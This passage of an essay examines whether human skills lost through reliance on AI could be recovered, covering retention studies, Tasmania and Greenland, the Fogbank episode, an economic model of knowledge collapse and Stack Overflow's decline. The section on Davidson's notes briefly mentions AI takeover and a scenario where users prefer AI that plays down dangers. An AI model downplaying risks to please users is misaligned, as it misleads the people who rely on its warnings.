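Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, tested retention and relearning after a longer gap. Their 25 medical students had taken an eight-hour course in stitching a slit in a 6-millimetre silicone tube under magnification, and had practised for no more than an hour since. The course had cut the time they needed by about 25 minutes, to a median of 28.5. A year later they needed 34.1 minutes, so they had kept roughly three-quarters of the gain in speed. They had also kept two-thirds of the reduction in errors and 60% of the gain in quality.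 When they repeated the task after a short break, their speed returned to its level at the end of the course, but their quality marks recovered only partly. Some of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up, which the students had done before the earlier test.

Schildt and colleagues warn that the task was fairly easy and that people might not regain harder skills so readily. None of these studies tested people who had gone twenty years without practice, or people relearning how to judge a budget or a witness. Within these limits, the evidence supports the critic. A professional who has relied on AI for a year or two can probably regain a skill much faster than a beginner could learn it.

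### Finding someone to teach

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but this effect, known as savings, helps only those who once had the skill. The obvious remedy for never-skilling, in which people never acquire the skill at all, is school. Children don't inherit skills such as long division, so every society already has to rebuild its whole stock of skill every few decades. A generation that missed out would not pass its ignorance on genetically.

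A few people who still have a skill can pass it on to many others. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country have the skill, and that each can train ten others in five years. If everyone they train teaches at the same rate, 11,000 people have the skill after five years, 121,000 after ten and about 1.3 million after fifteen. AI could do some of this teaching too, since tutoring programs that give hints, like the one in the Turkish experiment, are easy to copy. But these tutors are available only while the AI works.

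Something like this regrowth happened in north-west Greenland. *Introducing the North Water* reports that the Inughuit no longer had bows and arrows, fishing spears or kayaks when outsiders came upon them in the early nineteenth century. By the early 1860s a visitor counted only about a hundred of them. Some 16 Inuit then arrived from Baffin Island. One of these migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that he had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, spear salmon and shoot reindeer, which they had not been hunting. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* adds that the abandoned technologies needed wood, which was scarce until European ships brought it to trade, so the Inughuit may have lacked materials as much as knowledge. Even so, they recovered these skills because the Baffin Island Inuit had kept them.

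Tasmania is the less hopeful case. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes how rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, while the people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools grew rarer in the archaeological record and vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanished about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians had still not resumed fishing when the Europeans came.

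Henrich explains the losses with a model in which each learner copies the most skilled person around. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original, and the more people try, the better the best copy is likely to be. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how widely copies vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. The skill holds steady only if ln N equals α/β − 0.577. For a simple skill with α/β = 5, that takes about 84 people. For a hard one with α/β = 8, it takes about 1,700. If the pool of learners fell from 5,000 to 500, the simple skill would go on improving while the hard one decayed.

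For AI, N would be the number of people who still practise a skill. Critics of the enfeeblement argument often expect hobbyists to keep skills alive, with good reason, since people still ride horses and play chess although machines outperform both horses and human players. But people choose hobbies they enjoy, and few will take up tasks like reconciling pension accounts. If Henrich is right, the remaining practitioners must also be fairly numerous and in touch with one another, or their hardest skills will fade even if they keep practising.

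Archaeologists dispute nearly every part of the Tasmanian story. Henrich himself reports the suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians never fished and had no fishing skills to lose. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review that found no overall decline, because Tasmanians who gave up simple bone tools went on to make more complex things, including canoes. The paper also describes an experiment in which people improved paper planes over successive generations if they saw one earlier design, but not if they saw two or four.

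In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) point out that the model's link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common. They also argue that a shrinking population can make up for the loss of gifted learners by practising more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that if people copy the best performer even some of the time, change is slower but the break-even population stays the same. They add that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, not the census count, and that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case.

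Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for lasting loss, but the comparison with Greenland still shows that recovery depended on having others to learn from. The Inughuit had neighbours who had kept the skills, whereas the Tasmanians, if they lost anything, had nobody to learn from for ten thousand years. If every country handed the same work to AI in the same few decades, humanity as a whole could be in the Tasmanians' position, though it would have records, which is a large difference.

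### What records preserve

Some records have served very well. Workers at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says it still uses those papers to make decisions. But when the plant closed in 1989, the laboratory says, somebody boxed up the papers and sent them to a vault, where people almost forgot about them.

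Newcomers can also work out a good deal for themselves from records. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, though they already had doctorates in physics and did not have to build the weapon.

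One worry about relying on AI models as a record of knowledge is that developers increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the last. After twelve rounds, four-fifths of the rare words had disappeared from the training text. When a tenth of each round's text was fresh human writing, about half the rare words survived. Keeping all the old text prevented the loss completely. So in a world that does not change, careful archiving is enough to preserve knowledge, though it does not ensure that people still know it.

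### Responding in time

The critic's several ways of recovering lost abilities all require somebody to decide to use them. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect that somebody would. Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, was answering a paper on gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans could lose influence over their civilisation step by step with no AI seizing power. In notes he calls very rough, he contrasts this danger with an AI takeover or a coup by people using AI. It might be too late to respond once either of those became apparent, and powerful AIs or people would be fighting the response. With a gradual problem, people would have time to study it as it unfolded, using better tools than they have today, and if everyone were losing out, everyone would want to fix it. He concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can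 wait.

Davidson adds that if researchers have solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people actually want), leaders will have truthful assistants, far cleverer than they are, that would warn them if they were heading for catastrophe. He also thinks that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish.

Enfeeblement is also gradual, so the argument about time applies to it too, but the argument about noticing applies less well. People who lose influence can often see the loss in who owns things and who makes the rules, whereas people who lose a skill while using a tool still see good work, as the Turkish pupils did when they overestimated how much they had learned. For the same reason, the desire for status may encourage people to delegate rather than keep their skills. Until the tool fails, an accountant who delegates everything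 could easily look more successful than a colleague who insists on checking by hand.

The argument about incentives also assumes that people will still be competent to respond. In Davidson's scenario, a few dozen heads of state and company bosses could coordinate to keep their power, and he finds it hard to see why they would not. Enfeeblement involves the habits of millions of people, though a government can do a lot to change them through schools and licensing rules without persuading each person.

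There is some experimental evidence that warnings from AI can help. Maier and colleagues showed people a message during fraction practice that made them ask for fewer complete answers. An honest assistant that tracked someone's unaided work for years could do better. It is less clear whether people would choose such an assistant, and Davidson himself gives the best reason for doubt. In his strongest version of the opposing case, people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, firms sell it to them, and users treat warnings from the remaining sceptics as an attack on their status. He still considers total disempowerment much less likely than the other dangers he compares it with.

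Waiting also has a drawback that his argument leaves out, since nobody can go back and measure how well people performed before they delegated.

### If the AI works, and if it fails

A critic can make the case without settling whether lost abilities could be recovered. If AI stays reliable, people will miss the lost skills no more than they miss the skill of shoeing horses. If it fails, the disaster is an outage, which engineers know how to prepare for.

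The first case is persuasive for many skills but assumes that reliability looks after itself. Le's work suggests that it does not. In a changing world even a perfect copy goes out of date. If φ is the share of facts that fresh information supplies in each generation of models, and u is the share that change, then a line of models that copies perfectly ends up holding this share of the true facts:

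q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − u))

If 5% of facts change each round and fresh information covers 10% of all facts, the models end up current on about 69% of them. If fresh information covers only 2%, they end up current on about 29%, and with no fresh information they eventually know nothing current. Le tested the pattern on 2,000 invented facts, and the models gave more outdated answers the faster the facts changed.

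So reliable AI needs a supply of people or machines that find things out. The possibility that machines could do this weakens the point considerably. Le lists programs that verify answers among the sources of outside information, and an AI that runs its own experiments would be another. A version of the first case therefore survives, in which AI could stay reliable without human help by learning directly from the world.

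People may also keep learning because it benefits them. Le draws on Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about animals and people who can either copy others with little effort or do the work of learning for themselves. Copying spreads while it is rare, since most of the answers available to copy are right. As fewer people learn for themselves, copied answers become less reliable, until learning is as worthwhile as copying and the number of learners stops falling. Some people would then keep learning indefinitely, provided that they can tell good answers from bad ones and still have the means to learn.

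The outage case depends on whether rebuilding a skill takes longer than people can do without the service it supports. If a city's water stops today, a skill that takes two years to rebuild won't help. Urgent services therefore need a backup in place beforehand, such as a second AI from another supplier, a simpler system that runs locally, or trained staff. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that essential institutions that share the same models or infrastructure may all fail together. A second AI built on the same model would therefore be a poor backup. All of these backups can be bought, and the critic is right that providing them is ordinary engineering.

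The two cases leave out AI that keeps running but is wrong or serves somebody else's interests. In the simulator, pilots with misleading instruments had no outage to react to. A government that could not run its tax system without one foreign supplier would have no outage either, but would have trouble refusing that supplier's demands. These are real losses of control even though nothing stops running, and backups help only if somebody notices the problem and dares to switch. But neither loss is obviously permanent, and governments do get out of bad contracts.

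### What could make a loss permanent

To show that lost abilities would stay lost, proponents need a cause that continues after people notice the loss. They usually point first to competition, which puts any firm that stops to retrain at a disadvantage. A regulator can remove that disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every firm, and the cost may be small. Suppose a tenth of workers hold essential jobs, the country keeps one in twenty of them as a reserve, and each reservist works without AI one day in five. Even if reservists produced nothing on those days, the country would lose 0.1% of its working time (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2). Countries that compete with one another already spend far more than that on armies.

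Markets might even restore a lost skill without intervention, since scarce skills command higher pay. That works when customers still want the human version. If AI does the job for less, nobody will pay for the human skill until the AI fails, and a high salary offered then cannot immediately produce an engineer who takes five years to train.

A second proposed cause is that people who lack a skill cannot tell that they lack it. One example is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, the agency responsible for the warheads made Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records, and then lost almost all the staff who knew how to make it. In 2000 the agency listed the material as one of its highest risks. Yet it dropped the idea of a substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank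 again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The confidence lasted until March 2007, when the final batches turned out to have problems. A failed batch is clear evidence that something is wrong, and most technical skills have a similar test. Judgement has none, so misplaced confidence is a more plausible obstacle to recovering self-government than to recovering engineering skills. A society that wanted to know whether its judgement had declined could partly remedy this by setting its pupils exams from earlier decades, without machines, and comparing the marks.

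Proponents also point to tacit knowledge, which people pass on only by working together. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. If only a few people have it and they don't pass it on, it is lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons by losing the practical skills needed to build them. Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, thinks such knowledge can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

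The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a Los Alamos journal, recounts how staff rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records and got a purer product than before. The new material did not work as intended, because the warhead design depended on an impurity in the old material. Staff revised the process to put the impurity back and got the revised process approved in 2008. GAO puts the overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year. Of that money, $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping another plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

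Los Alamos titled its account of the episode "Lost Knowledge Regained", and the agency, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, maintained that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. In *Curating the Stockpile*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico takes the episode as proof that the skill came back once somebody made it a priority. The group opposes new warheads and so has an interest in that reading, but the dates support it. The recovery relied on much that had survived, including a pilot plant, working physicists and a rich government. If related skills had also been lost, it would have taken much longer. Even then, it is hard to call recovery impossible, since people first invented all these skills without teachers.

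Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how to make disarmament as hard to reverse as possible. Eroding tacit knowledge is only part of his answer, which also includes dismantling the materials and institutions, changing what the weapons mean to people, and setting up new forms of governance. By analogy, an enfeebled society would be hard to restore if it lost its skills, the institutions that teach them, and the belief that they are worth having.

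The last proposed cause of permanent loss is that people who have never been independent may not want to be. Henrich reports that Tasmanians watched Europeans haul in great catches and were disgusted by the idea of eating fish, although they accepted other things the visitors offered. The Inughuit, however, took up the kayak when somebody showed them one. Fading desire is the most plausible cause of permanent loss, because every way of recovering an ability depends on people wanting it back, and that desire could fade without anything going wrong.

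To be permanent, enfeeblement would have to last in every country and every later generation. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of deciding to recover what its ancestors gave up. The chance that none does is about 35% over ten generations (0.9^10) and about 4% over thirty. If the chance instead starts at 10% and halves with each generation, because there are fewer teachers and people know less about what they are missing, the probability that recovery never comes is about 81%. Nobody knows which assumption is nearer the truth. Those who rank enfeeblement among catastrophic risks need some process that makes recovery steadily less likely. The most precise attempt to describe one is an economic model in which a low stock of general knowledge sustains itself.

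## An economic model in which lost knowledge does not return

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society whose members each make sensible choices but together use up their shared knowledge, and then have no private reason to rebuild it. Daron Acemoglu had shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for other work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, recount that people on social media were soon presenting the paper as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. The paper actually derives the conditions under which "knowledge collapse" would happen, meaning a self-reinforcing fall to a lasting state in which society holds little general knowledge.

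### How sensible choices run down shared knowledge

In the paper, general knowledge is what a whole community can use, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or a saver's debts and plans. A good decision needs both. In the basic version of the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who notes every symptom cannot treat a disease without understanding it.

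The decline happens in steps:

1. Someone who works through a problem gets a private answer and, as a by-product, adds a little to what everybody knows. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault repairs her own system and may also publish the fix.
2. She does the work for the private answer. Her public contribution helps strangers and is too small to make any difference to her.
3. AI begins to supply the private answer, but not the public contribution.
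4. She makes less effort, which costs her little because the AI's answer is good.
5. Everybody else does the same, so shared knowledge gets fewer additions while the world keeps changing and making old knowledge obsolete.
6. People who know less in general gain less from working on a particular problem, so the next generation makes even less effort.

Economists would call general knowledge and effort complements, because more of one makes the other more valuable. AI advice about the particular case substitutes for effort. The decline in general knowledge can reinforce itself, because the advice removes one reason to make an effort and the loss of knowledge then removes another.

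Kallel and El Louadi reduce the process to one line:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G′ is the stock one period later. Each period, a share δ (delta) of the stock goes out of date, and each unit of people's average effort, e, adds λ (lambda) to it. AI does not appear in the equation because it acts only through e. Kallel and El Louadi warn that their simplification may misstate parts of the original model, which measures knowledge by how precisely people can estimate a changing quantity.

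### A toy economy with invented numbers

Let δ and λ both be 0.1, so that a tenth of the stock of knowledge goes out of date each period and full effort adds 0.1. Let a be the accuracy of AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose people make full effort (e = 1) when (1 − a)G is at least 0.3, and little effort (e = 0.2) otherwise. Here 1 − a is the part of the answer that the AI leaves to the person, and G reflects how much general knowledge makes the work worthwhile.

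With these numbers the stock always drifts towards e, so there are two lasting states, a rich one at G = 1 and a poor one at G = 0.2. In the poor state (1 − a)G cannot exceed 0.2 even without AI, so people never have enough reason to work harder. The rich state lasts only while 1 − a is at least 0.3, so if accuracy goes above 0.7, only the poor state remains.

Suppose that a rich society with a = 0.5 adopts an AI with a = 0.8. Effort drops at once, and after t periods the stock G is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ᵗ. If the society then went back to a = 0.5, people would return to full effort only if G were still at least 0.6. If it stopped using AI altogether, they would do so only if G were at least 0.3.

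| Periods at a = 0.8 | Stock G | If accuracy is cut to 0.5 | If AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.63 | Effort recovers | Effort recovers |
| 7 | 0.58 | Effort stays low | Effort recovers |
| 19 | 0.31 | Effort stays low | Effort recovers |
| 20 | 0.297 | Effort stays low | Effort stays low |

After seven periods, going back to the old AI no longer helps, even though people had previously made full effort with that AI available. After twenty periods, even banning AI does not help.

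Compulsory effort can still reverse the loss. Suppose the government keeps the AI at a = 0.5 and requires everyone to make full effort for a while, for example through schooling. Starting from the lowest level, G = 0.2, seven periods of this raise the stock to 0.62. People then choose full effort for themselves, and the government can drop the requirement. Under private choice the loss is permanent because one person's effort doesn't change G, so nobody has a reason to start.

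### How strongly people must react to AI

In the full model, effort falls smoothly instead of switching between two levels. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the trap exists only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1% change in the reward for effort changes effort by more than 4%.

The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when the stock of knowledge is already small. Halving the stock then cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, and cuts the reward for effort to about 71% (1/√2). If the elasticity is exactly 4, people's effort also falls to a quarter (0.71⁴), just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to about 18% and the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to 35% and the stock grows back.

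Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, and a nearly perfect AI would bring it close to zero. But any stock above zero would regrow once people stopped using the AI. An elasticity above 4 is high, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by more than a third. The paper does not estimate the actual elasticity, but it notes that rules requiring some effort, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic.

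Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy for a society at risk, in which a regulator first blocks all personal advice from AI until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then allows it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. Their proof assumes that the stock is still high enough to recover without AI, which in the toy economy means acting within nineteen periods. It also assumes that the regulator's own judgement has not declined along with everyone else's, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a society that has lost the capacity for self-government.

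Rogers' paradox, which Le applies to AI, implies the opposite, that learning becomes more worthwhile as copied answers get worse. The two models differ on whether a shortage of knowledge makes learning more or less worthwhile. A shortage probably makes an isolated fact more worth learning, because a scarce correct answer is valuable. But in a subject like medicine, someone who lacks the basics gains little from studying a hard case.

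The basic model also holds AI accuracy fixed as general knowledge (G) declines. Kallel and El Louadi describe advice getting worse as its sources thin out and treat this as part of the collapse, but in the model it can prevent one. If accuracy is 0.8 × G instead of a constant 0.8, G falls from 1 to about 0.7, the AI becomes bad enough that people resume full effort, and G then fluctuates between about 0.70 and 0.76. This safeguard depends on users noticing that the answers have got worse, and it doesn't help a society already in the poor state.

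### Five criticisms

Kallel and El Louadi accept that the model identifies a real cost which markets ignore, and they make five criticisms of it.

The caveat that matters most for permanence is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. The modellers expect it to vary a great deal, because liability, licences and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers working at their own skills, while people in unsupervised jobs may let theirs go quickly. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, similarly objects that everyone in a generation of the model is identical and that the generations never overlap. Variety helps in the toy economy. If at least one person in eight always makes full effort, the poor state rises to G = 0.3 and removing AI at any time brings recovery. If AI is only returned to a = 0.5, recovery requires half the population to always make full effort.

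Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the elasticity by comparing teams and firms that get AI assistants at different times and tracking what their staff contribute publicly, such as documentation and shared code. Such a study would capture the short-run reaction, but they note that the long-run reaction could be quite different once norms have adapted.

They also object that the model has fixed categories of knowledge, so it includes the skills that AI destroys but not the new ones it creates, such as judging a machine's work. This is a fair description of what the model leaves out. But they concede that nobody knows whether the new skills would make up for the old ones, and the airline pilots were bad at checking machines. Their appeal to the record of earlier alarms adds a reason for caution but does not address the mechanism.

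They object to the remedy because no company wants to make its product less accurate, and an international cap would be hard to define and verify. They accept that particular professions could restrict AI advice, as some already restrict other kinds of advice. They would rather strengthen the institutions that collect and check what people find out, such as universities and open repositories. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare in their model. Compulsory schooling avoids the objection too, because it acts on people's effort without limiting the AI.

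The remaining criticism is that AI produces general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi add a term for this:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe + γA(a)

A(a) is the output of an AI with accuracy a, and γ (gamma) is the rate at which that output adds to the common stock of knowledge. They call γ = 0 the model's most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist.

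The criticism is less damaging than it looks, because Acemoglu and colleagues drop that assumption in an extension of their model. Machines then add a steady flow of knowledge, so the state of zero knowledge becomes one of low but positive knowledge. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock of knowledge, provided that machines cannot fully replace what people contribute. In the toy economy, machines that add 0.04 each period raise knowledge in that low state to 0.6, and a return to a = 0.5 is then always enough for recovery. Machines that add 0.08 make up for all the lost effort, so G stays at 1 even with the AI at a = 0.8. People would still be enfeebled, since they would make only a fifth of their former effort.

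### Whether AI's mathematics counts

Events in 2026 showed that γ is above zero in at least one field. On 6 October OpenAI published AI-written work on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company listed 63% as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

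Twelve days after the release, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other famous conjectures. The proof was formalized in Lean a day later, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI published both the prose and Lean versions.

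It is less obvious that a proof few people understand belongs in G. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 papers "if and when" they understood them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

Most knowledge, even when humans produce it, is understood by only a few people. Patients benefit from pharmacology they could not explain because whoever prescribed the drug understands it. A result that only a dozen specialists grasp can therefore count as general knowledge if they can apply it, question it and teach it to others. In the model, general knowledge makes people's own effort more worthwhile. A result that no person understands may still be true and useful, but it does not have this effect.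 Suppose that machines in the toy economy add 0.08 each period and people absorb only a quarter of it. The usable stock would then settle at 0.4, and a return to a = 0.5 would not revive effort, even though the archives would hold as much as ever.

Mathematics is also the field most favourable to AI. A computer can check a proof, and a theorem never goes out of date, so δ is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues expected machines to produce real novelty where it can be verified mechanically, such as by proof-checking. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, thinks OpenAI disclosed too little to show whether its method would work outside such fields. AlphaFold suggests that machines can produce knowledge outside mathematics, though experiments can check its predictions too. The knowledge most exposed to collapse keeps changing and takes years to test, such as how to manage a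 new crop disease or run a tax office.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best-known evidence for the model concerns Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall continued, and *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 108,563 new questions for November 2022 and 25,566 for December 2024, a drop of 76.5%.

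Easy questions were the first to decline. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI to grade the difficulty of a sample of 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after it, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in topics on which the site already had plenty of material, where a chatbot trained on that material would be most useful.

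These are shares of a shrinking total, so they do not show that people now ask more hard questions. If the same shares held across the whole site, programmers would have asked about 16,300 advanced questions in November 2022 and, at the later share of 54%, about 13,800 in December 2024.

A drop in questions does not always mean a loss of knowledge. The thousandth question about how to write a loop adds almost nothing to shared knowledge. The topics that lost the most questions already had the most answers, so the model's λ was probably small for them. But people who ask easy questions may be the ones who answer hard ones ten years later. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research finding that the decline was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the site, while experienced contributors stayed.

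Kallel and El Louadi raise the rival explanation that programmers still reason through the same problems, but in private chats and company documents that researchers cannot see. The knowledge would then have moved out of public view without being lost. That would still harm anyone who relies on public knowledge, though a company that collects the conversations could in principle share what it learns with the public.

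Part of the decline might also have happened without AI. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* calls AI an accelerant and points to Stack Overflow's owner dismissing 28% of its staff in October 2023. The layoffs are weak evidence for this, because ChatGPT had been available for almost a year by then.

The evidence from Reddit, a network of discussion forums, is stronger. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Text detectors gave no sign that AI-written posts were hiding a decline. Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated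 the comparison for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. They note that when Stack Overflow is compared with other websites, the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

This weakens the claim that ChatGPT alone caused the early 25% fall. It does not account for a fall of three-quarters, concentrated in the questions that a chatbot answers best. The main comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had yet to try a chatbot. The two sites may also differ in what their users want, since a programmer wants working code and someone with a landlord problem may want to hear from a person who has had the same one. The model predicts large declines where people only want the answer and small ones where something else keeps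 them involved.

Kallel and El Louadi think the most distinctive test is whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where the public stock of knowledge has shrunk. The decline should appear first in programming. So far coding assistants have improved while Stack Overflow has shrunk, which is evidence against collapse in that field, though a few years may be too short for the effect to appear.

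### Passing on expertise at work

A second formal model, in which no one reduces their effort, reaches a milder conclusion. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how tacit skills pass from experts to novices. Each person spends the first half of life as a novice and the second as an expert with the same skill their mentor had. Machines take over some of the novices' routine tasks, so the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need go to weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less.

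Output rises as soon as firms adopt the machines, but growth can slow afterwards, even if there are as many entry-level jobs as before. As an illustration, suppose a leading expert trains four novices and each of them later trains four more. After three generations, 64 people have the skill. If automation means each expert trains only three, 27 people do. The skill still spreads, but more slowly. It would die out if leading experts trained fewer than one successor each, but this can't happen in Ide's basic model because every working expert hires several novices.

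Novices cannot pay money for places with the best mentors, even though the training would raise their later earnings. They start with no money, they cannot borrow because no lender can repossess a skill, and their wages cannot fall below zero. They can offer mentors only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable.

The effect can also reverse if the machines save experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and train more novices than before. Technologies that create new work for novices also raise growth. Ide reads the early evidence as closer to the harmful case, because junior workers have fared worse in occupations more exposed to AI. But there are not yet data on those workers' next jobs, so nobody knows whether they are learning from weaker mentors. Finding out would require records of which firms and senior colleagues young workers end up with, as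 well as how many have jobs.

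## The objection that enfeeblement is a judgement about how people should live

Even if AI left people with far fewer skills and nobody ever reversed the loss, the enfeeblement argument would still need its fifth step, that the result is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. A critic can grant the earlier steps and still ask why anyone should prefer a skilled life to an easy one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika invite this objection by calling an enfeebled world "morally undesirable" according to objective list theory. They add that people would have less control of the future. The two claims need separate defences. The welfare claim is that an idle, unskilled life is worse for the person living it, even if nothing ever goes wrong. The control claim is that people who have lost too much skill and judgement can no longer govern themselves or correct the machines that act for them.

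Dependence can be bad for a person's welfare without being much of a threat to their control. Bertie Wooster, in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, depends for nearly everything on his valet Jeeves, whose judgement is far better than his. Someone might think Wooster is wasting his life, but he largely keeps control of it as long as he can sack Jeeves and would notice if he needed to.

### What makes a life go well

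Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, are good for people regardless of pleasure or desire. Perfectionism, the view that developing human abilities is valuable in itself, offers one explanation of why such things belong on the list. Political perfectionists think policy may promote these things.

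The theories disagree about a contented person who has no skills to speak of:

| Theory | Is that life worse for the person? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, if it is equally pleasant |
| Desire theory | No, if the person gets what they want |
| Informed-desire theory, which counts what people would want if they knew all the facts | Only if a fully informed person would want the skills |
| Objective list theory | In one respect, if skill is on the list, though other goods may make up for it |
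| Perfectionism | Yes, unless the person develops other abilities |

Hendrycks and Mazeika take objective list theory from *Well-Being*, the philosopher Roger Crisp's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Crisp points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can think that idleness makes for a very poor life and also that nobody may interfere with it. To get from "worse for people" to "morally undesirable", Hendrycks and Mazeika need a further premise, for example that a world is morally better when people's lives go better. Most people would accept something like that. Hendrycks and Mazeika also do not say what is on the list. Even if the list includes skill, an enfeebled population with more time for its friends might gain as much as it lost.

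Another part of their paper contains better advice. Since nobody can be certain of any one moral theory, Hendrycks and Mazeika want AI systems to take that uncertainty into account. The same treatment can be applied to enfeeblement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hedonism and desire theory both give a skilled life and a contented dependent life 80 points out of 100, while objective list theory gives the dependent life only 50. Somebody who finds the three theories equally plausible would then score the dependent life at

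(80 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 70

The loss is 10 points, compared with 30 for someone convinced of objective list theory. This calculation assumes that the theories' scores share one scale, which is debatable. Still, it suggests that someone unsure of objective list theory has reason to make the welfare complaint, though the smaller loss is harder to call a catastrophe.

Crisp reports that critics often call objective list theories élitist, because the theories count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge or skill benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. This avoids the élitism, but it also gives up the claim that contented people who do not want skills are worse off without them. Another answer is that a theory can be élitist and still be true.

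Perfectionism does not reliably support the enfeeblement argument either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), some perfectionists think that great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives. If achievements by machines count, someone with that view might welcome a world of idle people and brilliant AI mathematicians.

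### Whether a government may take sides

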